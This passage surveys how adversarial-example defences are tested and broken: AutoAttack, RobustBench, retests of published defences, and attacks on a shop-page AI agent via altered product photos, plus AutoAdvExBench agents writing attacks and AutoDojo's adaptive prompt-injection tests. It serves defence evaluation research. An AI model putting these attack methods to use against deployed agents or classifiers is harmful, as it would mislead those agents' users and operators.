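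These results are much better than DiffPure's, and the AutoAttack test used full gradients. But the defence's developers ran the attacks themselves, on few images, and AutoAttack had been much weaker than PGD against DiffPure. The learned addition is also trained on examples of attacks, so the strongest version loses some of purification's independence from particular attacks. Under BPDA, one version's accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 93.6% on unaltered images. Such a small drop is little evidence of robustness, particularly because BPDA is known to be weak against diffusion models.

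*Keep It Real* argues instead for learned image compression. Some compression models are designed only to keep the rebuilt image close to the original, while others also make it look realistic by inventing plausible detail, such as leaves on a tree. The table shows a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet under the best adaptive attack for each. CRDR is a compression model with an adjustable level of realism.

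| Defence | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |

Realism helped in every pair of models tested. The researchers argue that realistic reconstructions are harder to attack because they stay close to the images the classifier was trained on, and not because of gradient masking. However, the attacks usually ran for only ten steps, so longer ones might reduce the advantage. Even at 4/255, the best compression model kept only 39.0% accuracy, below the 46.7% average for the adversarially trained ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison.

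### Purifying what an AI agent sees

Attackers have a new way to target AI agents that read web pages, because anyone who supplies a picture for a page can alter it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tests purifiers in this setting. Its agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads both images and text. The agent sees a shop page with five products and has to choose the one named in the search box. The attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product so that the agent picks it. At the attack budget of 64/255, people can see the change but still recognise the products.

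Lin and colleagues compared JPEG compression with a diffusion purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, which they sped up to use four denoising steps. Each defence lowered the agent's accuracy by 3.0 points on unaltered pages. They then attacked 60 pages, using both an oblivious attacker and an adaptive one who knew the defence and optimised the attack through it on each page.

| Defence | Oblivious attacker | Same-page adaptive attacker |
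|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG lost most of its apparent robustness, while the diffusion purifiers kept more than half of theirs. The version with more noise did best but lost 5.3 points on unaltered pages. Divide-and-Conquer normally adds extra noise to the regions the model attends to most. Leaving out this extra noise made no clear difference to accuracy under the oblivious attacks, so the overall noise level seems to matter most.

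Purifiers can also destroy information that an agent needs. Most diffusion models work on images of a fixed size, and shrinking photographs to 256 by 256 pixels before purifying them lowered accuracy on questions about text in the photographs by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at the original resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points.

The diffusion purifiers' accuracy under adaptive attack is likely to fall further. Lin and colleagues extended the attack from 60 steps to 180 and restarted it once on 20 of the pages. Accuracy with the fixed noise level dropped from 95% to 80%, so the shorter attack had not reached its full strength. Divide-and-Conquer lost only 2.5 points.

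## How should a defence be tested, and what happened when published defences were retested?

A sound test has to be adapted to the defence. DiffPure's developers overstated its accuracy by more than 20 points even though they tested it with AutoAttack. In two 2020 studies, researchers retested published defences, running AutoAttack on more than 50 models in one and building a separate attack for each of thirteen defences in the other. Nearly every model was less robust than its developers had reported, although standard PGD training lost only a few points of accuracy.

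### A procedure for testing a defence

To check a claim of white-box robustness, the tester should:

1. state the threat model, including the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows;
2. attack the whole system, including every preprocessing step and detector, with BPDA or averaged gradients where the defence requires them;
3. increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling;
4. restart from random points, again until accuracy stops falling;
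5. raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero;
6. run a gradient-free attack and transfer examples from other models, to see whether they succeed where the gradient attack failed.

The extra steps and restarts test whether the attack has converged, and the larger budgets and other attacks test whether it was working at all. If accuracy levels off at 20% even when the budget is large enough to replace the whole image, the attack is failing on the remaining images and probably misses adversarial examples at the usual budget too.

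| Warning sign | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above zero at a huge budget | The attack has a bug or no useful gradient | Check that the loss rises during the attack |
| An adaptive attack does little better than an oblivious one | The attack does not really account for the defence | Backpropagate through every part |
| A gradient-free or transfer attack beats PGD | The gradients are misleading | BPDA, averaged gradients, more gradient-free restarts |
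| One step works better than many | The longer attack gets stuck or has bad settings | Other step sizes, random starts |
| Two common losses give very different results | One loss has vanishing gradients, or the code has a mistake | Rescale the logits, read the code |

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found several of these signs in published papers. One paper proposed a detector for speech recognition that transcribes part of a recording separately and rejects the recording if the result doesn't match the start of the full transcript. Its developers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, although enough noise can make any recording unrecognisable. A corrected attack always succeeded, at a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

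Another defence, mixup inference, blends the input with other images and averages the network's outputs over the blends. Without it, the network had 42.5% accuracy under attack. With it, the defence's developers reported 63.4% under an oblivious attack and about 57% under an adaptive one, a suspiciously small gap. Their adaptive attack averaged several finished adversarial examples, each produced by an attack that didn't work well. When Tramèr's team backpropagated through the blending at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, so the defence added only 1.4 percentage points.

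A third paper reported that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with the logit-difference loss. The gap is normally a few points. Tramèr and colleagues read the paper's code and found that its version of PGD never took the sign of the gradient. When the classifier was confident, the cross-entropy gradient was so small that each step barely changed the image.

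### Why the worst case counts for each image

Suppose a model is tested on ten images. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 3 to 6. The model's accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the average is also 60%. But an attacker who runs both can fool the model on images 1 to 6, which reduces its accuracy to 40%.

The tester should therefore count an image as correct only if the model survives every attack on it:

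$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_a(i),$$

where $c_a(i)$ is 1 if the model labels image $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, averaged over attacks instead, which Croce and colleagues list among its shortcomings.

### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack applies this rule to four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced it because even careful researchers often chose poor settings for PGD. The four attacks are:

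- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- APGD with a new loss called DLR, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, also with nine target classes;
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients, with a limit of 5,000 queries to the model.

The three gradient attacks in AutoAttack each take 100 steps per run. To save time, AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks.

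APGD explores the allowed region with large steps, then refines the result with smaller ones. It starts with a step of twice the budget, large enough to cross the allowed range in one move. It checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size.

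The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss deals with vanishing gradients. Its untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(x)_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 2. The DLR loss is $-2/8 = -0.25$, and the correct class has a probability of about 88%. If a developer multiplies every logit by 100, the model gives the same labels as before. But the probability now rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, while the DLR loss is still −0.25.

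The choice of loss mattered more than APGD's automatic step size. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with DLR.

### The retest of 49 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. Accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight of those 13. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Some papers had tested only a subset of the test images, so sampling error may explain some of the smallest differences.

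The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models: Mądry and colleagues' network, a network trained with Wang and Zhang's variant of adversarial training, a network that Pang's team trained with a new loss, and the k-winners-take-all network by Xiao's team. Each layer in k-winners-take-all keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the image make the outputs change abruptly. The budget is 8/255 for the first three models and 0.031 for k-winners-take-all.

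| Attack | Mądry | Wang and Zhang | Pang | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 92.80% | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 59.09% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| APGD, DLR | 44.28% | 33.61% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 31.19% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 64.22% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 29.35% | 0.00% | 18.50% |
| Reported by developers | 47.04% | 58.6% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

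The attacks give similar accuracies on Mądry and colleagues' network but very different ones on the others. Testing Pang's network only with APGD and cross-entropy would have given 89.48% accuracy for a model with no robustness at this budget. Wang and Zhang's model was trained on adversarial examples and still lost 29 points, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee that the reported figure is accurate.

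On k-winners-take-all, the gradient-free Square Attack did much better than the three gradient attacks, which is one of the warning signs above. Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench, restarted Square Attack 30 times and lowered accuracy from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack had exposed most of the exaggeration but still overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by 11 points. It now prints a warning whenever Square Attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result.

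Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each step. All nine were less accurate under attack than reported, seven of them by more than 10 percentage points. Since a randomised model can fail by chance, they averaged each attack's success over five runs before choosing the best attack for each image.

### Which defences does RobustBench exclude?

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only models on which that test is usually reliable. It has three restrictions:

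- The model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, which rules out rounding. BPDA can deal with rounding, but the attacker has to choose a different approximation for each defence.
- The model must give the same output every time. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also changes what robust accuracy means, because one image can be right on one run and wrong on the next.
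- The model must not run an optimisation loop on each input. Backpropagating through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds often block standard attacks without adding much robustness. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes one such defence, a "barrage" of random image transformations. Its developers tested it using PGD with approximate gradients and claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

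The restrictions exclude most purifiers but not ordinary adversarial training, which meets all three. A fixed PCA projection also qualifies, but DiffPure is excluded because it is random, and Defense-GAN and PixelDefend because they run a search on each image. Adversarial training's dominance of the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that it beats purification. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear.

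The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself instead of relying on developers' figures. It also accepts results from stronger attacks by outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Researchers routinely try new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, so it has been tested unusually thoroughly. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the network's accuracy under the two best attacks differed by only 0.03 points.

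### Thirteen defences that had adaptive tests

The defences in the ICLR 2018 case study had mostly failed because their developers tested them with unsuitable attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They wanted to know whether these better tests could be trusted.

They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. Their attacks defeated all thirteen, reducing accuracy substantially below what had been claimed. The developers of twelve confirmed the findings, and the thirteenth team did not reply. The results show that an adaptive test in the original paper was not enough to make a result reliable, but the sample was not random, so they don't show that every defence of the period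 would have failed.

The attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. One defence took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Its developers had reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5%, even though their budget of 0.031 was less than a third of the original budget.

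Several of the original attacks used a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class with the highest score. Its developers tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the cat detector gives a photograph of a cat a score of 5 and the dog detector gives it 3. If the attack raises both scores by 4, its loss rises from 3 to 7, but the system still chooses "cat".

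Tramèr and colleagues instead increased the gap between one wrong class and all the others, trying every wrong class in turn. With a threshold that rejects 5% of natural images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, lower than for ordinary PGD training. They had expected this defence to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

### ME-Net, from claim to break

ME-Net was one of the thirteen, and it is a form of input projection. It treats an image as a matrix of pixel values, deletes a random share of them, and rebuilds the matrix from the rest. The rebuilt matrix should have low rank, which means that a few simple patterns add up to it:

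$$M \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each pattern combines one column $u_i$ with one row $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values, while each pattern needs only 65 numbers (32 for the column, 32 for the row and one for the strength). A few patterns can capture much of the structure in a natural image. The developers hoped that deleting pixels and rebuilding the image would destroy the more delicate structure of the attacker's changes. They trained the classifier on many rebuilt versions of each training image.

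Defences similar to ME-Net had already failed, including Guo and colleagues' pixel removal, but ME-Net's developers had tested it with black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. Their strongest attack used BPDA with the identity function as the smooth substitute. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ME-Net's accuracy was 35%, or 50% when combined with adversarial training.

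The developers' two adaptive attacks had been less effective than this. The first computed a change to the rebuilt image and added it to the original, and the second restricted the gradient to low-rank patterns. An adaptive attack that is less effective than a more general one is probably poorly suited to the defence.

The main mistake in the tests was the handling of randomness. The developers restarted the attack several times, but each step still followed the gradient for a single random choice of deleted pixels. The next step used different pixels and could undo much of the progress. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged 40 gradients at every step. The table also includes Croce and Hein's results for ME-Net.

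| Attack | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, one gradient per step | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA, 40 averaged gradients | 15% | 32% |
| AutoAttack, 20 averaged gradients | 18.2% | 26.3% |

The two teams may have tested different versions of ME-Net, since Croce and Hein list its reported accuracy as 40.8% and 52.8%. Both teams still found that the version without adversarial training lost more than half of its claimed robustness.

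Adding ME-Net to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack to 32% or less, whereas the same type of network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone. This is probably because ME-Net's developers used their weak attack to generate the training examples. Buckman and colleagues' thermometer encoding had failed in the same way.

Tramèr and colleagues then looked for the source of the remaining 15%. They found that one of ME-Net's two rebuilding methods hardly rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, and its output looked much like the image with pixels missing. When they attacked the classifier without preprocessing, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had therefore made the classifier slightly robust, which partly supports the developers' reasoning. Most of the remaining robustness seems to come from the classifier, with the projection adding little at test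 time.

### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. AutoAttack was tested on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and only partly succeeded on two that they had broken completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors.

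Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences. It would have corrected nearly all the published figures in the retest, using about as much computation as the original tests. But a good score doesn't establish that a defence with an unusual design is robust.

Researchers have also tried to automate the choice of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that builds a set of attacks from AutoAttack's components. Talluri cites another attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. It addresses cases where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the attack in a poor direction. These methods can improve on AutoAttack, but their components may still be unable to handle a new defence.

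The argument against automation applies to any fixed attack, but not to a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it, as a human expert would. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language models can do this. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and counts as breaking a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images.

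| Attacker (2025) | Real defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The work was split into four stages, so Carlini and colleagues could see where the agents failed. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and built a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working multi-step attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. None of the models in the first round of tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version lacked.

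Other failures fit Tramèr and colleagues' argument better. When a defence had misleading gradients, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found a way around them. In one case, a step had no gradient, and the model invented one that was useless for finding adversarial examples.

A perfect score may be impossible, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained models. AutoAttack, for example, would narrowly fail to break Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, since it leaves accuracy at 44.04%, just over half of the network's 87.14% on unmodified images. On the other hand, the language models' training data may have included published attacks on some of these defences. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since even giving a model the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

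Nobody appears to have published AutoAdvExBench scores for models released in 2026. The benchmark's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current agents can do. The 2025 results show that agents can automate part of the work of breaking defences, including on real research code.

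*AutoDojo* (2026) also uses adaptive attacks, in this case to test defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its automated attacker adapts to each defence without access to the model's parameters. Across ten defences and five models, tests with fixed attacks often overstated how well the defences worked.

### Why do weak tests persist?

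One reason defences are tested with weak attacks is that strong ones can take too long to run. ME-Net's slower rebuilding method takes about a second per image on an ordinary processor. Attacking 10,000 images with 200 steps and 40 gradients per step would take 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years on one processor. Adversarial training with this method would take around ten processor-years. Developers may have little choice but to test such a defence on a few images with a short attack, though the result is much less reliable.

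Incentives also favour weak tests. A stronger attack lowers the accuracy developers can report for their own defence, and outsiders gain little by correcting them. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. RobustML, a website that collected independent tests of defences, relied on volunteers, and Croce and colleagues report that too few contributed.

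Researchers who try to retest a published defence often can't run its code. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 varied defence papers with public code, but could run the defences from only 46. Most of the others still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions.

Developers may also know their defence well but have little experience of attacking one. Attack papers have usually described only the attack that worked, without the failed attempts or the reasoning that led to it. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this encourages developers to copy an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. They therefore described their own false starts and advised readers not to use their attacks as templates.

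Knowing about the problem doesn't always change how researchers test. In 2026, Khan and colleagues cited the retest of 49 models but tested their own classifiers with only FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network keeps 88.50% under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 0.3. Khan and colleagues describe their robustness figures as measurements, not guarantees. Their new training method may well help, as they found, but a stronger attack would probably lower the 52.9%.
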